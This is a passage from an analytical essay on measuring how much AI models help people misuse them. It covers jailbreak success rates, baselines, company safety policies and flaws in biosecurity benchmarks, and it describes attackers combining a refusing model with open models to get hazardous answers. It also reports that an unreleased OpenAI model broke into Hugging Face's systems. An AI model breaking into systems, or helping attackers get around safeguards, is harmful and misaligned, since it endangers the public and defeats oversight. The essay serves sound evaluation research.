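For a judge that checks only for refusals, the attack success rate and the jailbreak tax combine into the share of all questions that the attacker gets answered correctly:

correct answers = ASR × BaseUtil × (1 − JTax)

Suppose a safeguarded model could answer 80 of 100 questions correctly without its safeguards. An attack gets it to respond to 90 of them, an attack success rate of 90%, but halves its accuracy from 80% to 40%. The attacker receives 36 correct answers (40% of 90) and 54 wrong ones. A weaker model with no safeguards responds to all 100 questions and gets 60 right. The attacker gets 24 fewer correct answers from the safeguarded model than from the weaker one, so the uplift is negative despite the 90% attack success rate.

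The uplift depends heavily on the size of the loss. With a loss of about 17%, the two models would provide the same number of correct answers. At 8%, close to the average for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the attacked model would provide 66 and the uplift would be 6 points. A tester who assumed a 50% loss because older models had lost that much would miss this gain, so testers have to measure the loss for the particular model, attack and kind of task.

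A test of uplift should therefore compare correct, usable answers from both models, marked to the same standard. If the judge checks whether answers are correct, the success rate already includes any loss of accuracy, and applying the tax would count that loss twice. In the earlier example, the figures of 78 and 85 need no adjustment if experts marked both sets of answers for correctness. If the 85 were only checked for refusals, about 92% of them would have to be correct to match the free model's 78 correct answers.

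## How counterfactual uplift is defined and which baseline to use

Testers can mark two models' answers to the same standard and still not know what a person gains from either model. To define that gain exactly, let B stand for the resources a person has anyway, such as a search engine and a library, and let M stand for the model under test. Y(B) is the result the person would get with B alone, and Y(B + M) is the result with the model added. The person's uplift is

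U = Y(B + M) − Y(B)

Statisticians call the two terms potential outcomes. Researchers can observe only one of them for each person, because a novice who repeats the task has already learned from the first attempt.

Researchers can estimate average uplift by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. The two groups will then tend to be alike in skill, patience and everything else, so the average result in the group without the model estimates what the other group would have achieved without it. The difference between the two averages estimates the average uplift.

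The same average uplift can come from different effects on individuals. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, for an average uplift of 20 percentage points. In every hundred people, the model may have turned 20 failures into successes and changed nothing else, or it may have turned 30 failures into successes while misleading the ten people who would have succeeded alone. The trial's results fit both cases, so the share of people helped could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. If those people were all trained biologists, the model would have given novices no uplift, and researchers could find this out only by recruiting enough of each group to compare. Applying the volunteers' average to people who want to build a weapon also requires assuming that both groups would use the model equally well.

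### What a complete definition fixes

The formula has a definite value only for a particular actor, task, baseline resources, time period and outcome measure. Company thresholds usually specify only some of these. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model reaches the middle tier for CBRN weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The actor is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The definition includes no time limit and no figure for how much assistance is meaningful.

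Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for different actors. One concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a team that wants to develop a novel weapon and has millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The team's baseline includes hiring, so a model crosses the threshold if it can replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred people. Basic laboratory advice could give the graduate a large uplift and the team none.

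The length of a trial alone can determine how much uplift it finds. Suppose a novice would finish a laboratory task in two weeks with the model and in ten weeks without it. A four-week trial would record success with the model and failure without it, which is the largest possible uplift. If the trial lasted twelve weeks, the novice would succeed either way, and the researchers would find no uplift even though the model saved eight weeks. The longer trial would have shown this gain if they had measured time to completion instead of success or failure.

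### Three comparisons with the same name

Researchers use "uplift" for comparisons between two models, between people with and without a model, and between a world where a developer releases a model and one where it does not. The 7-point gap between 78 and 85 comes from comparing two models, so it leaves out the person who must ask the questions and act on the answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies test people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people working with the model. Suppose the model alone answers 85 of the hundred questions correctly and novices using it answer 50. The novices are failing to get the right answers out of the model or to recognise them, and a 7-point gain in the model's score might not help them at all. If the novices also answer 85, they may simply be passing on the model's answers, and the model's score is a good guide to theirs. People and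 models can also do better together than either does alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

Comparing a world with the model to one without it means accounting for how many people would use the model for harm and how everyone else would respond. A model that raises the success rate of ten attackers by 20 percentage points adds two successful attacks on average, while one that raises the success rate of a thousand attackers by 2 points adds twenty. Defenders may also use the new model to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit, and an experiment with individual volunteers will not measure that effect.

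### Danger that the model does not cause

In a hypothetical large trial, people with no laboratory training try to make a harmless virus. Half have an AI model, half have only the internet, and 60% of each group succeeds. The model's uplift is zero, but the result is still alarming because it means that many untrained people could already do this kind of work. Making models refuse to help would not reduce their number. A government that wanted to reduce the risk would need other measures, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order.

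Researchers need to publish the success rates of both groups, because reporting only the 60% success rate with the model would make the model look dangerous, and reporting only the uplift would hide the danger altogether. The same 20-point uplift can also describe very different situations. A rise from 1% to 21% makes a rare ability fairly common, while a rise from 60% to 80% adds to an ability that was already common.

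*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between marginal risk and total risk, which it calls absolute risk. It says that companies find marginal risk easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare for their probability to be estimated reliably. But a company that considers only marginal risk may miss that the total is high. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models.

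### The candidate baselines

In the trial above, the internet group might have relied on AI-written answers shown above search results. The new model would still have added nothing, but AI could be the reason so many people succeeded. Whether the measured uplift includes AI's contribution depends on what the researchers count as part of the baseline.

The table uses the earlier example of a model that answers 85 of 100 questions under attack. The baseline figures are newly invented for this example, except for the free model's 78.

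| What the actor would otherwise use | Questions answered | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and textbooks, with no AI | 30 | 55 points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 50 | 35 points |
| A free unguarded model | 78 | 7 points |
| A competitor's model with weaker safeguards | 85 | 0 points |

**Internet search** is the obvious baseline for a novice because nearly everyone has it, but its content changes over time. A trial in 2021 and one in 2026 could both give their control groups "internet access" but provide very different help. Researchers who want a baseline without AI have to turn off AI-written answers and block chatbots.

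**Textbooks, manuals and published papers** contain a great deal of hazardous knowledge. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because open language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information is also on the public internet. However, a novice may be unable to apply what a textbook says, and OpenAI's tiers reflect this. The lowest CBRN tier covers models that collect public information only an expert could act on. The next tier covers help that resembles talking to an expert, including successful troubleshooting, which a non-specialist would struggle to get from manuals or the open internet.

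**Existing open-weight models** are a natural baseline for a new open-weight release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argue that a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. They also explain that the model as first published is the wrong thing to measure, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish an altered version that ordinary users can download without special skill. The baseline should therefore be the most capable altered version the actor could get. But the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so a novice's realistic alternative may be a smaller, weaker model.

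**Competitors' closed models** are harder to use as a baseline because they have their own safeguards. The baseline depends on how much an attacker can get past those safeguards, which a rival company is badly placed to know. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overestimate a competitor's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards. Either mistake sets the baseline too high and makes the company's own model look less harmful than it is.

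One option is to fix the baseline at **a world before modern AI**, but developers use different dates. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between those dates, so OpenAI's definition counts any help they gave as uplift, while Anthropic's includes it in the baseline.

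### From uplift to marginal risk

Choosing a baseline is only part of estimating the risk that a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for the whole assessment. They designed them for open-weight models, but most would suit any release.

1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk without the model.
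3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk, given the risks and defences already in place.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, including by using AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six studies could not show that open models had added risk, though this did not make them wrong.

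Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases, with opposite results. One was the use of AI to turn pictures of real people into sexual images without their consent. People had long done this with photo-editing software, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, and many of the models could run on a phone or laptop. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable and the available defences weak.

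The other case was automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find flaws first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk low, but said they were assuming that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

The evidence for the fourth step has changed since 2024. Tse and colleagues describe the capabilities of the most advanced open-weight models as increasingly at the frontier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra, a closed model that was then upcoming, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The low rating from 2024 can't be carried forward, although it's still unclear how much risk open models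 now add, since defenders have better tools too. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption about attack and defence, a reader can see which part of the assessment to redo.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that the baseline need not be the present state of the world. For example, a developer could compare an open release with offering the same model through a controlled online service. That comparison requires an honest estimate of how well the service's safeguards work, and they warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. The six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model, because they leave out its benefits. They also cover only risks that someone has already thought of.

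### Before AI or after it

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) divides baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which kind they use. It warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every new model look safe while the combined risk became unacceptable.

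In an invented example, three companies have released equally capable models. Without any of them, 10% of a group of actors would succeed at a hazardous task. With any one of them, 40% would succeed, and having two or three makes no further difference. If one company withdrew its model, the actors would switch to another and the success rate would stay at 40%, so each company concludes that its own model adds nothing. Each is right about its own model, but the three models together have raised the success rate by 30 percentage points.

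Dividing the uplift by order of release is not much help, because it assigns all 30 points to the first company and none to the other two, although the three models are now interchangeable. Another method, which economists call the Shapley value, averages each model's contribution over every possible order of release. Each model comes first in a third of the orders, so each is responsible for 10 points. This is a reasonable way to share responsibility, but it does not predict the effect of one company acting alone, which is still zero. The rate would come back down only if all three companies acted together or a rule bound them all.

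Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

In the second example, developers release ten models one after another, and each raises the actors' success rate by 3 points over the one before. All ten pass a rule that no release may add more than 5 points over the best model already available, yet together they raise the success rate by 30 points. If the 5-point limit applied to the total rise since before the first release, the second release would break it, because the total would then be 6 points.

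The arithmetic is simple. Let R₀ be the success rate before the first release and Rₖ the rate after release number k. Then

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀

Each term on the left is an increase over a post-AI baseline, and the difference on the right is the increase over a pre-AI baseline. The two kinds of baseline are therefore consistent as long as someone adds up the increases. If ten different companies made the ten releases, that may be nobody's job. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* calls the resulting gradual escalation "risk creep". Tse and colleagues raise the same concern about successive open-weight releases and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend warrants a different threshold.

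### The case for each

A post-AI baseline is the right one for a developer deciding whether to withhold a model or strengthen its safeguards, because it isolates the effect of that decision. In the example of the three equal models, a company that withdrew its own would lose its customers and prevent no harm. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed historical standards could hold back careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused and the rest did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

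But the argument depends on attackers being able to switch models. Williams and colleagues list conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing the risk of misuse. Bad actors must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no extra advantage from using the two models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models often have different strengths.

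Partial switching makes a large difference to the three-model example. Suppose a quarter of the actors know only the most famous of the three models and would not look for another. Withdrawing that model, or guarding it well, would return those actors to a success rate of 10%. The overall rate would then fall by 7.5 points (a quarter of 30), compared with no change under the simple post-AI comparison. A careful post-AI baseline therefore contains what the actor would have used instead, which may be much less than the best model available.

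A pre-AI baseline has the advantage of tracking accumulated risk. Hospitals, police forces and software companies have to cope with the whole 30-point rise, however many developers contributed to it. A fixed baseline also lets readers compare results from different companies and years, and a reckless competitor can't raise it by releasing a dangerous model.

A 2021 baseline can make a model look dangerous even when the model makes no practical difference. A small model released today might far exceed the tools of 2021 and still be worse than a dozen free alternatives. The baseline also becomes harder to test as time passes, because researchers can keep volunteers from using AI for a few weeks but can't restore the internet of 2021 or people's habits of working without AI.

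Evaluators can avoid choosing between the two baselines by reporting uplift over both. In the table above, the uplift is 55 points over search and textbooks and 7 points over the free model. The 48-point difference is what AI had added before the new model arrived. A developer can use the 7-point figure to decide what to do about its own model, and a government can use the 55-point figure to decide whether the whole industry needs stricter rules. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use, rather than report both, and that they disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

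### Company policies on competitors' models

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table combines their findings with the later documents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Company | Date of the text | What the company compares its model with |
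|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023, for novel chemical and biological weapons; other developers' models, when deciding whether to proceed despite high industry-wide risk |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | The tools of 2021, for known biological and chemical threats |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Other developers' high-risk systems with weaker safeguards, when deciding whether to relax its own |
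| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security, when setting security levels |
| Meta | February 2025 | A world without the particular model under assessment |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Meta's test is the most exposed to the problem of the three equal models. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Under a literal reading, no model with an equally capable rival could reach that threshold. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

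OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version, explains that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply copying the least careful company, but they still allow its safeguards to weaken gradually. Each adjustment could be judged too small to meaningfully increase the risk, and OpenAI could keep lowering its safeguards as a competitor does while staying slightly more protective.

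The future of that clause is uncertain. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the company announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls the revision a rewrite. OpenAI's announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security in detail but does not discuss competitors' models.

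Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might have lowered its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small. The version in force since July 2026 no longer has this clause but gives the reasoning behind it a larger role. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. The unilateral plans include its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving.

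The new policy also sets a procedure for arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of proceeding and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. A further rule covers models that could largely automate AI research. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level can make a strong case for safety, it must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own models until it can.

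In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argues that the policy's February 2026 rewrite is a smaller change than it looks, because the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favours honesty about such limits over promises that a company would not keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, the competitors' models that serve as a post-AI baseline would become more dangerous, and the next company to compare its model with them would find it easier to pass.

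## What it means when a baseline model already answers most items

A company that compares its model with others has to know how dangerous the others are, and its best evidence is often a test score. In the running example, a free unguarded model answers 78 of 100 questions on a test of hazardous knowledge. This may mean that anyone can already get most of the knowledge the test covers. The score could also be high because the questions are harmless or easy, the judge passes bad answers, the model guesses well on multiple-choice questions, or its training data included the test. Testers can check for each of these explanations, and more than one may apply.

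### Harmless items

Some tests of harmful behaviour contain requests that are safe to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues audited the 160 requests used in a large comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods. The comparison's designers wrote ten requests for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use, based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. With no attack, the success rate ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and it was as high as 94% in some categories. Rates were very high for adult content, where the requests included tips on using adult dating apps and an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

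The audit also compared the ten requests on political activities with the wording of OpenAI's ban on political uses. Answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not break it in two. The clear case was a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused to answer. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as write talking points for a speech, without giving enough detail for the model to do it. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for attacks in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because answering would clearly break the policy in only one of the ten cases, a rate that high is weak evidence that the models broke it.

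To check for harmless items, testers can ask people who understand the threat to rate every item before anyone sees the results, and then score only the hazardous ones. Suppose reviewers find 40 of the hundred questions harmless, and the free model answers 39 of those while the safeguarded model answers all 40. On the 60 hazardous questions, the free model answers 39 (65%) and the safeguarded model 45 (75%). Removing the harmless questions lowers the baseline from 78% to 65% and widens the gap between the models from 7 points to 10.

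A quicker check is to see whether a model with strong safeguards refuses the items. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP without refusing. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons. The paper describes such questions as mostly adjacent to misuse, because answering them does no real harm and breaks no company's policy. The check is rough, because a model may refuse a harmless question that sounds alarming.

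### Public and easy knowledge

A question about something dangerous can still have an answer that anyone could look up. Brown and colleagues argue that web searches and open models without safeguards are enough to solve most existing safety tests. They tried a range of models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a common collection of harmful requests, and most of the models, including some fairly weak ones, scored above 80%. This shows that the requests are easy for models, but testers would have to give them to people who can use a search engine to find out whether they are also easy for people.

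If novices with web search answered 75 of the hundred questions, the free model's score of 78 would be unremarkable. If they answered 30, the free model would be supplying many answers that they could not easily find.

Existing biology tests differ widely in this respect. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compare WMDP's questions to a science quiz. They also criticise ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench set of biology tests. In ProtocolQA, models have to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) more informative. Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work and are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the web. Expert virologists with internet access scored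 22.1% on average, even on questions in their own specialities.

### A lenient judge

When the answers are free text, a judge that passes wrong answers raises the baseline (see the formula for judge error). Testers can check for this as before, by having experts mark a sample of the free model's answers or by putting errors into correct answers and counting how many still pass.

Judges can also be too strict. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed VCT, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, some responses opened with a refusal and then gave part or all of the answer. On one protein-design task, every run contained a refusal, yet the model scored above zero. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would record those runs as complete failures. If the baseline model behaved this way, such a judge would score it too low and overstate the new model's uplift.

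### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice test needs no judge, but a model can get some answers right by luck. Let k be the share of questions that a model knows, and suppose that it guesses at random among m options on the rest. Its expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k) / m

Solving for k gives

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Correcting for guessing among four options changes 78% to (0.78 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 71%, and 85% to (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 80%. The gap grows from 7 points to about 9 because the free model guessed more often, so lucky guesses added more to its score.

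This correction assumes that a model with no knowledge would score 25%, which is too low for some tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous material from training data, gave three models the answer options for WMDP's biology questions without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed at random.

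Poorly designed options explain part of this. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, and that options like "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear. Knowledge probably helps too, because a model that knows biology can reject false statements without seeing the question. If the hundred questions in the example had the same weakness and we treated a score of 50% as pure guesswork, the corrected figures would be 56% and 70%. Those are probably too low, while 71% and 80% would be too high.

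Models also differ in how well they can pick the right answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, filtered its items until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the questions hidden. GPT-5.6, which had no role in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. A smaller difference could produce the whole gap in the example. Suppose both models know 60% of the answers and, on the rest, the free model picks the right option 45% of the time and the safeguarded model 62.5%. They would then score 78% and 85%.

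Testers should therefore run every model with the questions hidden and report the result beside its ordinary score. They also need to check whether the model favors one answer letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the legal items with the questions hidden, higher than most of the other models, but only because it chose option A on 92% of the items and A was correct on 29%.

A stricter check removes the answer options, since an attacker with a real problem has no list to choose from. *Deep Ignorance* approximated this by having models assess each possible answer without seeing the other three. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on the full set of biology questions, 64.6% without the 405 that models could solve blind, and 46.3% on the version without visible options. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because the last version left out 197 questions that make no sense without options, and *AI-Enabled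 Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) warns that filtered sets can differ from the originals in content and difficulty.

### Items in the training data

If a model saw the questions and answers during training, it may repeat them without being able to help with a slightly different problem. This can distort comparisons as well as single scores. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a company that runs the same test on two versions of its system, unaware that its developers had added the test to the second version's training data. The comparison is invalid because only the second version was trained on the test, even though the company followed the same procedure both times.

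*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance* points out that finding an item online does not prove that a particular model trained on it. Comparing the test's release date with the model's knowledge cutoff gives better evidence. WMDP came out in March 2024, so *Deep Ignorance* included Llama 3.3, whose reported knowledge cutoff was December 2023. With the questions hidden, Llama 3.3 scored higher than the other two models, so memory of the test is unlikely to explain the high scores.

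The most direct check for memorization is to write new questions on the same subjects and keep them private. Suppose the free model scores 78% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones. The new questions might simply be harder, so testers also need a model that finished training before the old questions appeared. If that model scores about the same on both sets, the free model probably scored 18 points higher on the old questions because it had memorized some of them.

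### A dangerous baseline model

If the items pass all these checks, the most likely explanation is that the free model supplies hazardous knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models already add to the danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that most of the models it tested exceeded its threshold for hazardous biological knowledge and lacked sufficient safeguards. That threshold is based partly on an expert score of 60.5% on WMDP's biology questions. Scoring above 60.5% is weak evidence of danger, because models can score 50% to 55% without seeing the questions.

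Results on VCT are harder to dismiss. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks. The best score on VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025, and by then OpenAI's o3 was scoring about twice as high as experts. Because o3 is a closed model, its score doesn't show what free models could do at the time. Brown and colleagues estimate that open models have historically trailed closed ones by at least six months, so open models had time to catch up with o3 by late 2026.

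A high score on sound, difficult questions shows that a model has the knowledge, but only a trial with people can show whether novices can use it. If they can, a gain of only 7 points over the free model is not reassuring, because the free model already gives an attacker most of what the test measures.

### Testing only what the weak model fails

Whatever the reason for the baseline of 78, the free model missed only 22 questions, so no other model can beat it by more than 22 points. Those 22 points are the test's headroom. Brown and colleagues respond to this problem by building a test on which the baseline model fails almost everything. They define misuse uplift on a set of malicious tasks T as

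Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

The measure takes the share of tasks that an attacker completes accurately with help from a strong, safeguarded model and subtracts the share that a weak, unguarded model completes when asked directly, as in 85 − 78. Brown and colleagues argue that this difference measures uplift meaningfully only when the weak model does no better than random guessing. On easier tasks, a small difference may only mean that the weak model left little room for improvement.

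They set three criteria for the items:

- Weak models fail them, which leaves headroom.
- Strong models with safeguards refuse them, so the items test whether the safeguards work.
- Strong models without refusals can answer them, which excludes impossible questions.

To produce such items, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into 4,800 more harmful candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong models agreed about the answer, then narrowed those to the 1,227 that a Claude model refused. Finally, they tested two weaker open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, and kept questions answered incorrectly in at least four of five runs. Fifty biology questions remained, about 1% of the candidates. An appendix instead reports three rounds totaling 7,500 candidates, but ends with the same 50 questions.

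The new questions track ability in biology much better than WMDP does. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on the 50 questions had a correlation of 0.94 with a general measure of biology ability, where 1 means that the rankings match exactly. The correlation for WMDP's biology questions was 0.11. Ten models is a small sample, but the difference is large.

The answer key is less reliable, because Brown and colleagues treat an answer as correct when the three strong models agree on it, and models can share a mistake. The last filter makes this worse, because a weak model that gives the right answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Questions with faulty keys are therefore more likely to pass the filter than equally difficult questions with correct keys, and only experts can find them reliably.

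### Missing willingness and missing knowledge

Brown and colleagues then measured what an attacker could achieve by combining help from a weak open model and a strong safeguarded one. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused most of them. Combining its help with Qwen2.5-7B's raised this to as much as 50.6%.

A real attacker could start with a better open model than Qwen2.5-7B, so Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four stronger ones. The table shows the share of questions each open model answered correctly, alone and combined with GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5. The figures marked "about" follow from the other published results.

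| Open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points | 85% | 12 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points | 88% | 20 points |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | about 26 points | 83% | 33 points |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points | 81% | 47 points |

With GPT-5, the combined scores range only from 71% to 78%, so most of the variation in uplift comes from how the open models score on their own. Brown and colleagues attribute the low scores of Kimi K2 and Llama to refusals, but they define a weak model as one that complies with harmful requests, so those two models don't fit the definition.

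For a baseline model that refuses, the measured uplift has two parts:

uplift = (combined score − score without refusals) + (score without refusals − score with refusals)

Part of the uplift is knowledge that the open model lacked, and the rest is knowledge that it had but refused to provide. If Llama would have scored 68% without refusals, the same as Qwen2.5-72B, then 3 points of the 37-point uplift with GPT-5 would come from missing knowledge and 34 from refusals.

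An attacker could gain those 34 points without GPT-5 by using either a version of Llama without refusals or Qwen2.5-72B. The 37-point gain would apply to someone who had only the standard version of Llama and didn't know alternatives existed.

Testers can separate the two parts by using an unguarded version of each baseline model. Without one, they can report the refusal rate and the accuracy on the questions the model answered, as SecureBio does. The accuracy figure is unreliable when refusals are common. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens, so its score on the rest comes from a small and possibly unusual sample.

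### How filtering lowers the baseline

Even with an unguarded baseline, choosing questions because a model failed them makes it look weaker than it is. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, some questions survive the filter only because the model was unlucky. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least four wrong answers in five runs is

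(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

This is 6/32, or about 19%, for a question that the model answers correctly half the time, and about 63% for a four-option question on which it guesses at random.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions, and that the weak model guesses on half of them and answers the other half correctly 50% of the time. About 316 questions of the first kind and 94 of the second would pass the filter. The model would average about 13% on these questions in the five filtering runs, but its true accuracy on them is about 31%. If an attacker with help from a strong model scored 50%, a tester who took the baseline from the filtering runs would report an uplift of 37 points instead of the correct 19.

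Testers can easily correct for luck in the filtering runs by discarding those runs and putting the chosen questions to the weak model again. Luck in the first runs has no effect on the new ones, so the new average is a fair estimate of the model's ability on those questions. Brown and colleagues' results show the expected rise. A question could pass their filter only if at most one answer in five, or 20%, was correct. Qwen2.5-7B later scored between 28% and 33% on the 50 chosen questions without help from a strong model. The later runs did not repeat the filtering procedure exactly, so bad luck in the filtering runs may not account for all of the difference.

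The way questions are selected can also raise a baseline. A Qwen3 model was one of the three whose agreement set the answer key, so it had answered every question that was kept "correctly" at least once. If it was the same version as the Qwen3-235B in the table, that model's 73% may be higher than it would be on equally hard questions chosen without it, and its measured uplift may be too low.

### What fifty selected items can represent

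Rerunning the baseline model doesn't correct for the effect of testing only on questions it failed. Suppose that models A and B each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions, and that both answer the same 40. A tester who keeps only the 40 questions that A fails will find that B answers 20 of them, an uplift of 50 percentage points, even though the two models are equally good overall. Running A again wouldn't change this result, because A can't answer those questions. An attacker who can use both models does gain from B, but only on 20 of the original 100 questions.

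To estimate uplift on the whole set from uplift on selected items, an evaluator also needs results for the discarded items. The 50 biology questions are about 4% of the 1,227 that Claude refused. A strong model might add little on the other 96%, because the weak models could already answer many of them, or it might add a good deal on those that the weak models answered only sometimes.

Filtering also makes the questions specific to the model used to select them. Brown and colleagues selected questions that Claude refused, but when asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the final questions correctly and OpenAI's o3-mini answered 78% correctly. The questions therefore hardly test those two models' safeguards.

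The 50 questions are good evidence that a safeguarded model adds to what open models can do on some difficult items. They are also useful for comparing attacks or defences on equal terms. We can't use them to estimate how often an attacker would benefit, because they weren't sampled from the problems attackers face. To estimate that, testers would need to have experts list those problems, then test a sample from the whole list, including easy ones. They could still report results separately for the items the baseline model fails.

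### Benchmark saturation

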